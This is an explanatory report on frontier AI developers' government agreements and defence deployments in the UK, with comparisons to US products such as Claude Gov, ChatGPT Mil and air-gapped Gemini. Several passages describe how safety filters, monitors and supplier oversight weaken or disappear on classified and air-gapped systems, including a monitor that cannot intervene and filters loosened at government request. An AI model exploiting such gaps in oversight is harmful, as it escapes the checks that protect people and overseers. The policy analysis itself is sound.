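# Frontier AI developers' agreements with the UK, Canadian and Australian governments on national security use

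## What is a government version of an AI model, and who can get one?

Frontier AI developers train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2025, several have signed agreements with the governments of the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. They are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Cohere, which is included as Canada's main developer although its models are less capable than the leading ones. Some of the agreements concern civil services and are not binding. Others put AI on classified defence systems, or give users the developer has vetted a model that refuses fewer requests.

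The UK, Canada and Australia belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States and New Zealand, but membership does not entitle them to the AI models that American agencies use. The best-documented of those models is Claude Gov, which Anthropic announced in June 2025 for US national security customers only. Whether British, Canadian or Australian agencies can get a similar model, and whether they can do so without going through the US government, depends on what counts as similar.

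Strictly speaking, a government variant is a version of a model that the developer has changed for government users, through further training, looser filters or both. Many products with "Gov" or "Government" in their names are the ordinary model running in a more secure data centre, which protects an agency's data better but doesn't change which requests the model refuses.

### Four things that can differ

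In a hypothetical case, an analyst in a defence ministry has a forty-page report, marked secret, on a foreign army's missile units. She asks an AI model for a one-page summary. Whether she gets it depends on four separate things.

Her first obstacle is where the model runs. The report may not leave the ministry's secret network, so she cannot use a model on the public internet, even one that would do the task. She needs a copy that runs inside, either in a data centre that a cloud company has set aside for classified work or on an air-gapped cloud, which has no connection to the internet or to the supplier's own network. The US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense, and still often called the Pentagon) grades cloud services by Impact Level. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified material. Level 6 covers information up to secret, as Federal News Network explained in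 *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Putting a model on such a system does not change how it answers, and its weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, can be the same as those of the public version.

Even if the ministry has a copy of the model on the right network, the model may refuse to help with the analyst's report because its training made it cautious with documents that carry secrecy markings. No setting in the ministry's software will remove that refusal, because it comes from the model's weights. The developer has to train the model further on examples where helping with such a document is the right answer.

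Filters are separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out. A filter might block a good summary written by the model because it contains missile ranges and warhead weights. Google Cloud's customer guide, *Safety and content filters*, describes filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour, and says customers can adjust the blocking thresholds of some of them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* warns that real-time safeguards may block an output, and that a block does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. The analyst may not be able to tell a blocked answer from a trained refusal, but the remedies differ, because loosening a filter does not change the model's training.

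The last element is the usage policy, the developer's written rules on what customers may do. Even if the model gives the analyst her summary, her ministry may be in breach of contract. The developer can change these rules without changing the model. In June 2024 Anthropic offered two of its ordinary models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, to US intelligence agencies, and wrote exceptions into their contracts that allowed legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. It kept the bans on weapons design, disinformation campaigns and malicious cyber operations. Anthropic's current policy still provides for tailored terms with "certain governmental customers", and the clause does not limit these to American customers.

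In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. An agency that studies dangerous diseases will naturally ask questions that would look alarming from a member of the public. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over usage terms. The court did not record whether the model's training or a filter caused the refusals.

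### Claude Gov

In its June 2025 announcement, Anthropic described Claude Gov as a custom set of models built from government customers' feedback and already used by agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security". A person familiar with the product told the trade publication Nextgov/FCW that the models could operate in top secret environments (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*).

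Anthropic listed four improvements. The models understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in the languages and dialects that matter to security agencies, and interpret complex cybersecurity data better. They also "refuse less when engaging with classified information", which is what the analyst with the missile report needs. That wording does not cover other kinds of request, and Anthropic gave no refusal rates and did not say whether it had changed the training, the filters or both. It did say that the models had undergone the same safety testing as all its others.

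The court order gives some details that the announcement left out. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and, in some instances, intervene in real time. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot stop or alter an answer. Claude Gov's usage policy is also looser. By January 2026 it allowed the Pentagon's suppliers to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two restrictions that Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over. Claude Gov therefore differs from the public product in its safeguards, rules and location, and also in its training if the 2025 announcement is right about custom-built models.

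Much of this comes from Anthropic's own sworn statements, in a case where the company benefited from showing how little control it keeps. But the government had strong reason to contest those statements and did not. Neither side disputes that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, or see what users type. Improving a model requires training a new one to replace it. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model themselves before it goes into use.

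The 2025 announcement says the models are "exclusively for U.S. national security customers" and limits access to those who work in classified environments. An allied agency would therefore not qualify, even if it had its own secret network. Two months later, in August 2025, Anthropic (2025) set up an advisory council of former senators and security officials. One of the council's stated purposes was to strengthen "U.S. and close allies' capabilities" in fields such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, but Anthropic did not offer Claude Gov to allies as part of this. Anthropic's current product page, *Claude for government*, lists the Gov models as being for classified environments on Amazon's cloud and neither repeats nor lifts the U.S.-only rule.

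The same page also advertises Claude for Government, a similarly named application for US federal, state and local agencies and the organisations that support them. It typically receives new Claude models shortly after their commercial release, and runs in an environment that meets the strictest tier of FedRAMP, the US government's security scheme for cloud services. Its use on classified systems is still at the pilot stage. The court order seems to use the wrong name when it describes an August 2025 agreement to bring "Claude Gov" to all three branches of the US government, since that sounds much more like Claude for Government. About 500 US government organisations now use Claude in some form, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). That count covers organisations from federal departments to local governments, and doesn't show how many have the variant.

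### What OpenAI and Google offer

OpenAI's first product for US agencies, ChatGPT Gov, was its ordinary model hosted in a different place. Agencies could run GPT-4o, then the company's flagship, in their own space on Microsoft's Azure cloud, under the same usage policies as OpenAI's other services (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Gov*, 2025). In June 2025, OpenAI (2025) grouped its government work under one heading and added "Custom models for national security, offered on a limited basis". The announcement doesn't say what is custom about these models or who had received one, so they could be true variants, but this is unconfirmed.

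A "custom" government version of a model may differ from the public one only in where it runs. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), published in February, OpenAI promised a "custom version of ChatGPT" for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for unclassified work by its three million staff. It was to have safeguards in both the model and the platform, and to support "all lawful uses". When the product arrived at the end of August as ChatGPT Mil, a defence official explained the customisation to Nextgov/FCW (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026), saying the department had to build a separate environment because sensitive data cannot go onto a commercial model. Breaking Defense (2026) called the portal's tools "modified versions of the publicly available models", so the model itself may also have been changed, but nobody has said publicly that ChatGPT Mil refuses fewer requests.

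OpenAI says it does not supply "guardrails off" models for classified work and was unwilling to remove key safeguards to improve performance on security tasks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the models run only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI operates and updates, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. It also says other laboratories have reduced or removed their guardrails and rely mainly on usage policies. That claim should be treated with some caution, because OpenAI is a competitor and published it the day after winning the contract. The claim does fit what the court later recorded about Claude Gov's monitor, which cannot intervene. But it does not show that Anthropic dropped its safety training, and the court found that Claude Gov has at least some of the commercial model's protections.

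Google says publicly that government customers get the same AI as businesses. When Google Cloud (2025) announced that Gemini models would be the first on GenAI.mil, it quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promising Pentagon staff "the same advanced AI that businesses use every day". Dahut (2026), who runs Google's public sector business, wrote much the same about Gemini for Government, the package Google sells to agencies, in *Reflecting on a year of transformation and mission impact together*. Google also offers government another place to run Gemini, on air-gapped equipment that needs no outside connection. This equipment has Pentagon approval for secret data and an accreditation for top secret data.

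Reports of Google's classified contract complicate that picture. In April 2026 the Pentagon and Google agreed that Gemini could serve "all lawful use" in classified settings. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing earlier reporting by The Information, reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI kept full discretion over its own. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to stop the deal, wrote in a public post that Google "commits to modify safety filters at government request" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The contract is not public, but if these accounts are right, the Pentagon can obtain a Gemini with looser filters on request, which would count as a government variant even if Google never retrains the model. The accounts do not show that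 the Pentagon has made such a request, or what changed if it did.

In May 2026 the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* listed Google and OpenAI among eight companies whose technology would go onto its classified networks, but not Anthropic, because of the dispute. So American agencies now have several leading developers' models on classified systems, and the developers disagree publicly about how many of their safeguards should apply there.

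### Memoranda, contracts and vetted access

Governments get to these models, or merely to the companies, by three kinds of arrangement, which press coverage tends to call "partnerships" without distinction.

A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of shared intent that binds neither side and involves no purchase. Signing one does not in itself give officials access to a model, and a memorandum that mentions security may or may not lead to a contract years later. The UK government's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are memorandums of understanding.

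A purchase contract obliges a supplier to deliver something and a government to pay for what it orders. What the contract covers matters more than its size. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). That figure is a ceiling, and the department may order far less. Anthropic said its share of the work would include prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", so the contract pays for adapting a model by training it further on the customer's own material. By contrast, the agreement Anthropic reached in October 2026 with the General Services Administration, the US government's central buyer, sets a price for the ordinary products, giving agencies 40% off with no minimum spend.

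In a vetted-access programme, the developer checks who a user is and what the work is for before giving them access to a more capable or less restricted model. Anthropic's usage policy says such programmes give access "with adjusted safeguards" to applicants who meet the criteria, and names one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. According to *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), US public bodies have been able to apply to the cybersecurity programme on behalf of their security teams since 30 November 2026. Approved teams can use Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most advanced cybersecurity model, on a part of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate. That part of the cloud is suitable for work subject to US arms export controls, which require US government permission before a technology passes to foreign countries or foreign nationals.

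Vetted access is the arrangement most likely to reach an ally quickly, because it needs neither a defence tender nor a classified data centre. It also gives the ally the least, because the developer sets the criteria, decides who meets them, and loosens safeguards for only one field of work. An analyst who had passed the cybersecurity checks would have no reason to expect more help with a report on missiles.

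### The four-part test

An allied agency has a defence-adapted model outside American channels only if an arrangement meets four conditions at once. Only public evidence counts for each condition. Defence ministries do not publish everything they buy, so a missing record does not prove that no arrangement exists.

1. Is the model changed to refuse less? Further training or looser filters will do. A secure location, a government label or a more generous usage policy will not, because each can come with the ordinary model.
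2. Is the user an allied defence or security agency? Claude Gov fails here, on Anthropic's own description of its customers. A health ministry or a tax office in London, Ottawa or Canberra would fail as well, whatever model it had.
3. Is there a working means of delivery? The agency needs a copy that its staff can use on the system where their data sits. For secret material, that means a model already running on a classified network. A plan to put one there is not enough.
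4. Does it happen without US government approval or mediation? A direct sale that needs no licence passes. A delivery that waits for an American export licence, or that reaches the ally through a US agency's own system, does not.

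## What do the UK's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI commit anyone to?

The UK's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are not legally binding, as is usual for such documents. Each ends with a clause stating this and preventing the memorandum from affecting later procurement decisions. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the UK's technology ministry until the government broke it up in July 2026, signed both memoranda, and the Ministry of Defence did not sign either.

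Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, told MPs in September 2025 that the OpenAI memorandum gave no access to public data and committed the government to no spending. Parallel Parliament's *OpenAI* (2025) republishes his written answer. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported that Anthropic's memorandum also had no financial terms and was not exclusive.

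The rest of each memorandum lists subjects on which the company and the department intend to work together. Only OpenAI's list includes defence.

### The two texts compared

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the first memorandum, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), on 13 February 2025. It is a few hundred words long, and its main project is to explore how AI could improve the way people get government information and services online. The firmest wording is that Anthropic and DSIT "will continue their research collaboration" on what AI systems can do and the dangers they pose. They will do this through the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models for security risks, which was called the AI Safety Institute until the day of the signing.

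The rest of the memorandum is less firm. The two sides "intend to deepen" their partnership by exploring scientific research, the supply chain for advanced AI, support for start-ups and universities, and "Situational awareness". Despite its military name, the last item refers to Anthropic's Economic Index, data on how people use its models, which the government wants in order to understand AI's effects on the economy. The text does not mention defence, intelligence or policing. The supply-chain item might interest a defence ministry, but the text gives no details.

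When Anthropic announced the memorandum, it gave examples of governments already using Claude. One was its work with Amazon and the software company Palantir to put the model into classified American systems, but Anthropic did not offer to do the same for the UK. The other examples were a bilingual health chatbot in Washington, D.C., the European Parliament's archives and a tool in Swindon that makes documents easier to read for people with learning disabilities.

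The OpenAI memorandum, published on 21 July 2025, is broader than Anthropic's. Kyle signed it with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to look for uses of advanced models across government and the private sector. This "may include" initiatives across several departments to develop "sovereign solutions" to the country's hardest problems, in areas "such as justice, defence and security, and education technology".

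That half-sentence is the only mention of defence in either memorandum, and it promises very little. The work "may" happen, through joint initiatives. The next sentence gives their purpose as showing good uses of the technology in the UK and creating resources for British developers and start-ups. There is nothing about classified networks, security-cleared staff or changes to a model. A defence project under this clause could be a secure assistant for intelligence analysts or a workshop for small defence suppliers.

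In their memorandum, the department and OpenAI describe sovereign AI as the UK continuing to drive important research and taking an active part in developing the technology. The UK could do both while an American company keeps the model weights and decides who may use them, so the word "sovereign" does not make the commitment more specific.

OpenAI may take part in AI Growth Zones, the areas the government has chosen for data centres, and may help strengthen the UK's ability to train, test and run new models. The last section proposes a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI, to spread knowledge "across government" about what models can do and what risks they carry. Security agencies could benefit from that, since they too need to know what an adversary might do with a powerful model. But sharing information about a model, or giving AISI access to test it, does not give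 the agencies' analysts a model to use in their own work.

The government and OpenAI also publicised the deal differently. In its announcement, quoted in *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership* (Kirkwood, 2025), the government spoke of helping taxpayer-funded services "like security and education" make the best use of new technology. OpenAI (2025) summarised the memorandum as "non-binding commitments to explore" public and private adoption, infrastructure and work with AISI, without mentioning defence or security services.

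### What came of Anthropic's memorandum

The best-documented result is GOV.UK Chat, which answers the public's questions using government guidance. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built it on OpenAI's technology and later moved it to Claude, according to PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026).

DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the government's transparency record for the tool, describes how the tool worked in October 2025. The system first checks a user's question for personal data such as phone numbers and card numbers. Claude then classifies the question, and the system searches an index of about 100,000 GOV.UK pages for relevant passages. Claude writes an answer from those passages, and a model then checks it for poor quality, the wrong tone or anything that amounts to advice. The user sees the answer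 after this check, with links to the source pages.

The model in that record is the ordinary commercial version of Claude Sonnet 4, which the government has not trained further. It runs on Amazon's cloud, through a European region based in Ireland. The government's additions stop the tool from discussing matters outside the guidance, which makes it more restrictive than the public Claude. A government variant for intelligence work would need to be less restrictive than the public version.

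GDS widened access in stages. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reported that, in a survey of people who had tried the tool in the GOV.UK app, 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied. GDS then opened it to all users of the app on 26 March 2026. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Those numbers are small for a national service, but GDS had not publicised the tool during that period.

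It is hard to say how much of this the memorandum caused. A minister told the House of Lords in November 2025 that GOV.UK Chat accessed Anthropic's models "through an existing agreement with Amazon Web Services" (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2025), so the government could have used Claude without a memorandum. According to the department, Anthropic added advice and engineering support.

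The second project has a clearer link to the memorandum. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that DSIT had selected it to help build a GOV.UK assistant that would guide people through government processes as well as answer questions, starting with job seekers. Anthropic called this one of the first major outcomes of its work since the memorandum, but the government still seems to have put the work out to tender. Find a Tender (2025), the official site for public contracts, published a notice in August 2025 for an AI "companion" with the same first use, helping people entering or returning to work, and an estimated value of £0.

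Anthropic's engineers are to work alongside civil servants so that the government can eventually maintain the assistant itself. The UK would then control the software around the model, though the assistant would still depend on Claude, which Anthropic controls. The government expected a pilot to begin later in 2026, but it is not clear from the public record whether it has begun.

The official press release for the assistant, *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, also describes specialists building AI that runs offline or on secured networks for defence and security teams. The full headline includes "bolster national security", so a reader could mistake this for Anthropic's work. The specialists are a separate group of British researchers on one-year fellowships, which Meta is funding with $1 million through the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute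 for AI and data science. Their tools are to be open source.

### What came of OpenAI's

OpenAI's main public result is at the Ministry of Justice. In October 2025 the company announced an agreement to give 2,500 of the ministry's staff ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, after a pilot in which staff saved time on writing, legal and compliance work, research and document analysis. The ministry would also be the first customer to use a new option to store its data in the UK, though this does not bring the model under British control. OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025) presents the agreement and the storage option as part of the progress since the memorandum. Justice is one of the areas that the memorandum names, so this part of the clause has produced a result, although the staff got an ordinary office product through a separate agreement.

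Other tools often counted in OpenAI's favour predate the memorandum. When the company announced the deal in July 2025, its technology was already used in parts of Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants, in Consult, which sorts the public's replies to government consultations, and in a chatbot the government had built for small businesses.

In reply to a freedom-of-information request, DSIT said it had "not undertaken any trials" under the OpenAI memorandum. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported the reply in March, more than seven months after the signing. The request came from Valliance, an AI consultancy with an interest in faster adoption, but the quoted words are DSIT's. The reply covers only what DSIT did, so it does not contradict the Ministry of Justice agreement.

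The infrastructure clause has a troubled record too. OpenAI linked its sovereignty promises to Stargate UK, a plan with the chip maker NVIDIA and the data-centre company Nscale to run OpenAI's models on computers in Britain for work "where jurisdiction matters", which a defence ministry might well want. But according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, OpenAI apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project, and an earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard where the supercomputer was supposed to go. The computers may still arrive, but given these reports it would be unwise to treat Stargate UK as a means of delivering anything yet.

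There is no public record of any defence or security project that grew out of OpenAI's clause. Secret work could exist, but it would probably rest on something other than the memorandum, because Luke Pollard, a defence minister, said in April 2026 that his ministry engages with industry "solely within agreed contractual arrangements". He was answering a question, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026), about whether the ministry could force AI companies to support autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026) records that three months earlier Pollard had counted two AI contracts since July 2024, without naming the suppliers, and added that many other contracts contained some AI. OpenAI's models could therefore be part of another company's product, but his answer gives no evidence that they are.

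The government has since broken up DSIT. According to the Cabinet Office's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and AISI move to the Cabinet Office, while GDS moves to the culture department. The fact sheet does not mention the memoranda. They contain no binding duties, so it may not matter much which department takes them over, but an official who wanted to start a defence project under OpenAI's clause would now have to find out whom to ask.

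### Google's civil agreements

Google's arrangement with the UK resembles the other two, but Google's offers are more specific. Kyle (2025) announced the agreement on 9 July 2025 in *Peter Kyle's speech at Google Cloud Summit London*. Under it, Google aims to train 100,000 public-sector workers by 2030, and Google DeepMind, its London AI laboratory, is to work more closely with the government's own developers. Those developers had already used Google's Gemini model to build Extract, a tool that turns old handwritten planning documents and maps into data for local councils. Kyle said the partnership "could" lead Google to invest hundreds of millions of pounds in public-sector technology.

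The government later also signed a memorandum with Google DeepMind, which plans to open an automated research laboratory in the UK. Neither that plan nor anything in Kyle's speech concerns models for defence. Google sells cloud services to the Ministry of Defence under a separate contract.

### Vague deals and American suppliers

Critics attacked the OpenAI memorandum within days. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, called it "very thin on detail" and asked for guarantees about data security, according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*. The government has added little detail since. When an MP asked in March 2026 whether it had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Narayan named none. He pointed to the published texts, the GOV.UK assistant, OpenAI's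 work with the Ministry of Justice and AISI's testing, which he said had led OpenAI and Anthropic to fix dozens of weaknesses before releasing their models. His reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows that work is under way but gives MPs no target to judge it against.

Kirkwood, a fellow at the website Tech Policy Press, finds it ironic that the UK means to build "sovereign" AI with an American company's technology, and expects OpenAI's involvement to favour start-ups that use its products. She argues that once public services rely on a few large suppliers, those suppliers become hard to replace and regulate. She also objects to how the government chose them. It did not put the Google agreement out to public tender, on the grounds that no money was changing hands, but free training and early collaboration can give a company an advantage in competing for later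 paid contracts.

Kyle had already answered part of this in his Google speech. Accused of being "too close to big tech", he replied that meeting technology companies was his job. His main argument was that the public sector, which spends £21 billion a year on technology, had bargained badly because hundreds of police forces, hospitals and councils negotiated alone with much larger companies. They often overpaid, and some were stuck in decades-old contracts they could not leave. Kyle saw a central agreement with Google as a way out of this lock-in, whereas Kirkwood thinks the government is getting locked in again.

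GOV.UK Chat, at least, is not tied to one developer. GDS replaced OpenAI's technology with Anthropic's, and the arrangement with Amazon lets it test models from several suppliers. This is some evidence against the fear of being trapped by a single company, but the service still depends on the United States, because both developers and the cloud provider are American. For a defence ministry, that dependence is more serious than being tied to one company, because a decision in Washington could affect all three suppliers at once.

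The government's reply on that point is weak. Asked in March 2026 how many of its AI memoranda were with companies headquartered in the UK, Narayan gave no number. He listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere, and said that all had "significant office presence or headquarters in the UK". Only DeepMind has its headquarters there, and it belongs to Google's American parent company. A London office does not give the British government control over a company's model. Narayan added that his department had a commercial strategy for AI to help smaller British firms win government work (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026), which may benefit British suppliers in time.

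### The memoranda under the four-part test

Neither memorandum on its own gives an allied agency a defence-adapted model. Neither contains a promise to change a model so that it refuses less, which is the first condition. OpenAI's comes closer to meeting the second, which concerns the user, because it names defence and security as possible areas of work, while Anthropic's does not. But no defence or security agency signed OpenAI's memorandum, and it does not entitle any such agency to anything.

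Both memoranda fail the delivery condition because they don't oblige anyone to supply a model on any network, secret or not. The condition about US approval is harder to apply. The companies dealt directly with a British department, and neither text gives the US government a role. The memoranda therefore meet the condition in a sense, but easily, because an agreement to explore possibilities needs no export licence. Whether the US government would have a say later depends on what a company tried to deliver, and on which system.

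## What AI has the UK Ministry of Defence bought?

The Ministry of Defence has mostly bought secure computers that can run AI models, and software that connects models to military systems. It has published very little about the models themselves. A £400 million contract with Google Cloud could put Google's Gemini models on a secret British network, but neither the ministry nor Google has said publicly that Google adapted a model for it.

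### The £400 million Google cloud

The ministry and Google announced the contract on 12 September 2025, shortly before President Trump's second state visit to Britain. The government's press release, *Security delivered for working people as UK-US ties strengthened* (2025), says that "defence intelligence and national security specialists" will use the system to share secure information with Britain's partners. It presents the United States as the main partner and says the contract will strengthen secure communication links between the two countries. It describes the technology only as "AI, data analytics, and cyber security".

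Google Cloud added in its announcement that it would build the system on Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, its equipment for customers who want no outside connection. The ministry could then add Google's "advanced AI and machine learning tools". American agencies can already use the same equipment for classified work, which may help the two countries exchange information. Computer Weekly's *Google wins multimillion-pound contract to supply sovereign cloud services to Nato* reported that NATO's communications agency has since also bought the product, for classified work at a training and analysis centre.

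Google calls the British system a "sovereign cloud". The UK controls the data, which stays on British territory, and who can access it. But Google still owns Gemini and writes the software that runs the cloud, and it is recruiting a dedicated UK team to manage the technology. Google says it is supporting the project in line with JSP 936, the ministry's policy on the ethical use of AI. The policy covers how staff should develop and use AI, and does not change which requests a model will refuse.

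The contract clearly meets the four-part test's condition about users. A British ministry bought the system directly from the company, and the plan to share information with Washington does not in itself give Washington control of the cloud. Whether it meets the other conditions depends on what runs on the equipment.

### How a closed model runs in an air-gapped cloud

Gemini is a closed model, so Google does not publish its weights. Customers normally send requests over the internet to Google's data centres, where the weights stay. For an air-gapped cloud, Google has to send the model to the customer instead.

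Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* explains how the equipment and software arrive. Google first checks that the site has enough space, power and cooling, then draws up a design. A hardware company ships the computers already built into racks. The racks have no connection to the outside, so someone downloads the software on a machine with internet access, copies it to a portable drive and carries the drive in. Staff then calculate each file's checksum, a short code derived from its contents, which will not match the expected code if the file changed on the way. A model's weights presumably arrive in the same way.

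Once the weights are in place, the analyst can ask for a summary of the secret missile report. Her request travels over the ministry's own network to the racks, where the processors run the model, and the answer comes back the same way. The report and the summary stay within the premises that the network covers. The software that manages the cloud also runs on site, and either the customer or a partner company can operate it, according to Google Cloud's *Documentación de Google Distributed Cloud con air gap*.

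Updates to the model or a filter also have to come in on a drive and have no effect until the operators install them, so the copy on the secret network may be months behind the public one. The delay has an advantage for a defence ministry, because the model cannot change unexpectedly during an operation and staff can test each new version before using it.

The supplier also can't monitor customers as it usually does. On a public service, a developer can look for signs of misuse, tighten a filter for everyone at once or suspend an account. It can do none of this from its own offices once the model is behind an air gap. The ministry can still see a great deal. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026), by a Google vice-president, describes a tool that records every request to a model so that the customer can audit its own staff. Google's usage terms would still bind the ministry,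 but Google would have few ways of noticing a breach. Its UK team might see more than its headquarters does, depending on what access the ministry gives them, but neither announcement explains that access.

Anthropic is in much the same position with the Pentagon, while OpenAI insists on running its own filters there. A developer that wanted to run its own filters in a fully air-gapped British cloud would need its own security-cleared staff on site.

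Google also sells a "connected" version of its product, which runs Gemini on a machine in the customer's building but needs a constant internet link so that Google can check that nobody has tampered with the software. According to Google Cloud, if the link fails for more than 30 minutes, the part of the machine that holds the model shuts down until the link returns. The air-gapped version does not need this link, so a US government order to cut off supply would not immediately stop a model already running in Britain, though the ministry would still need Google for updates.

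The ministry may be unable to change a model's weights even if they are on its own racks. Google's equipment can keep data encrypted while the processors are working on it. This protects the ministry's secrets, but the same technique can also stop a machine's owner from copying or altering a supplier's model. To make a closed model refuse fewer requests, the ministry would probably still need the developer to retrain it or provide tools for doing so.

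### Is there a Gemini on the system?

The ministry could have ordered Gemini from the start. Google made Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro generally available on the air-gapped product on 27 August 2025, about two weeks before it announced the British contract. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) named several Singaporean public bodies among the early users, including the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which develops technology for the country's police and other security services. So Google was willing to supply Gemini to a foreign security agency for use on the agency's own premises. The release included tools for detecting harmful content, and Google did not present the models as different from those businesses use.

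Google's documents are inconsistent about which AI models air-gapped customers can get. Sambi wrote in April 2026 that Google already supported Gemini for them, but in June Google Cloud's *Available Generative AI models*, a guide to the models on the air-gapped product, still listed only two embedding models. An embedding model turns text into a list of numbers so that a computer can find documents with similar meanings, but it cannot write a summary. The guide may be out of date, or Google may supply Gemini under a separate arrangement.

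The standard product has other AI tools that an intelligence agency would want. According to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*, these can translate text in 105 languages, read text in scanned documents and photographs, and transcribe recordings in 13 languages. Customers can also run their own language models on the racks. The "advanced AI" in Google's announcement could mean these tools without Gemini.

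Some British defence staff are learning to use Gemini. Google Cloud runs a training website for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the ministry's research agency, with courses on building applications with Gemini and using it to analyse data. According to the site, the laboratory and Google also worked on defence problems with language models at an event. The courses are Google's standard ones and do not show which models the ministry has on its secret systems.

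There is no public evidence that Google has retrained a Gemini model for the ministry or loosened its filters. Google reportedly promised to adjust its filters for the Pentagon on request. The British contract could contain a similar clause, but nobody has reported one.

### Google devices for the Army

The Army wants to use the same technology in the field. In March 2026 the ministry gave notice that it intended to buy nine Google devices for large army headquarters, which may have no outside connection in wartime. The devices must work with secret material and be able to run entirely offline. According to the ministry's *Army next generation deployable edge, computation, and storage capability* (2026), they must also provide "AI models for local processing of text, video and translation".

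According to the notice, the ministry wants these devices to have the same architecture as a system called the Hyperscale Cloud Solution, and to make it easier to move applications from Google's air-gapped cloud into the field. The Hyperscale Cloud Solution is therefore probably the £400 million cloud, or closely related to it, although the notice does not say so. Janes reported that the ministry had planned a large secret cloud for sharing data well before it chose Google.

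The telecommunications company BT is the only authorised reseller of the devices. The ministry also planned to pay BT £3.7 million, before tax, to get the Army's applications working on them and maintain the system from April 2026 to March 2027. The Ministry of Defence's *Army support for integration and maintenance of edge, computation and storage capabilities* (2026) describes the work as an experiment to inform later decisions, with no commitment to a wider rollout. Both notices announced an intention to award a contract, so they do not prove that the ministry went ahead.

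The ministry has not named the AI models for these devices, but they may well be smaller than Gemini. To run Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's connected version needs a server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips, a lot of equipment to take to a field headquarters. One of Google's smaller Gemma models, whose weights anyone can download, might be more practical, and translation does not require a general-purpose model.

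The devices are also meant to run "decision support and targeting workloads". The notice does not show that the Army wants a language model that will help select targets, because the ministry lists the AI models and the targeting software as separate requirements, and targeting software need not contain a language model. If the Army does want one, refusals could be a bigger problem, since a model that tends to refuse to summarise a report on missiles may be even more likely to refuse to help choose targets.

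### Palantir and models inside other products

The ministry's other very large contract, with the American data-analysis company Palantir, is worth £240.6 million and runs from April 2026 to March 2029. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026) says the software supports "strategic, tactical and live operational decision making" at different classification levels and can work with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies. The previous three-year agreement was worth up to £75.2 million, according to Tussell's *Palantir Technologies UK Ltd / UK MoD Enterprise Agreement*, so the ministry has more than tripled what it may spend.

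The notice does not name a language model. Palantir has delivered Claude on classified American systems, but British users may not get the same thing, because Claude Gov is only for American customers and Palantir's software can combine and search data without a language model. The contract might show whether one is included. The ministry says anyone may request a redacted copy 90 days after the award, although the redactions could cover the names of the models.

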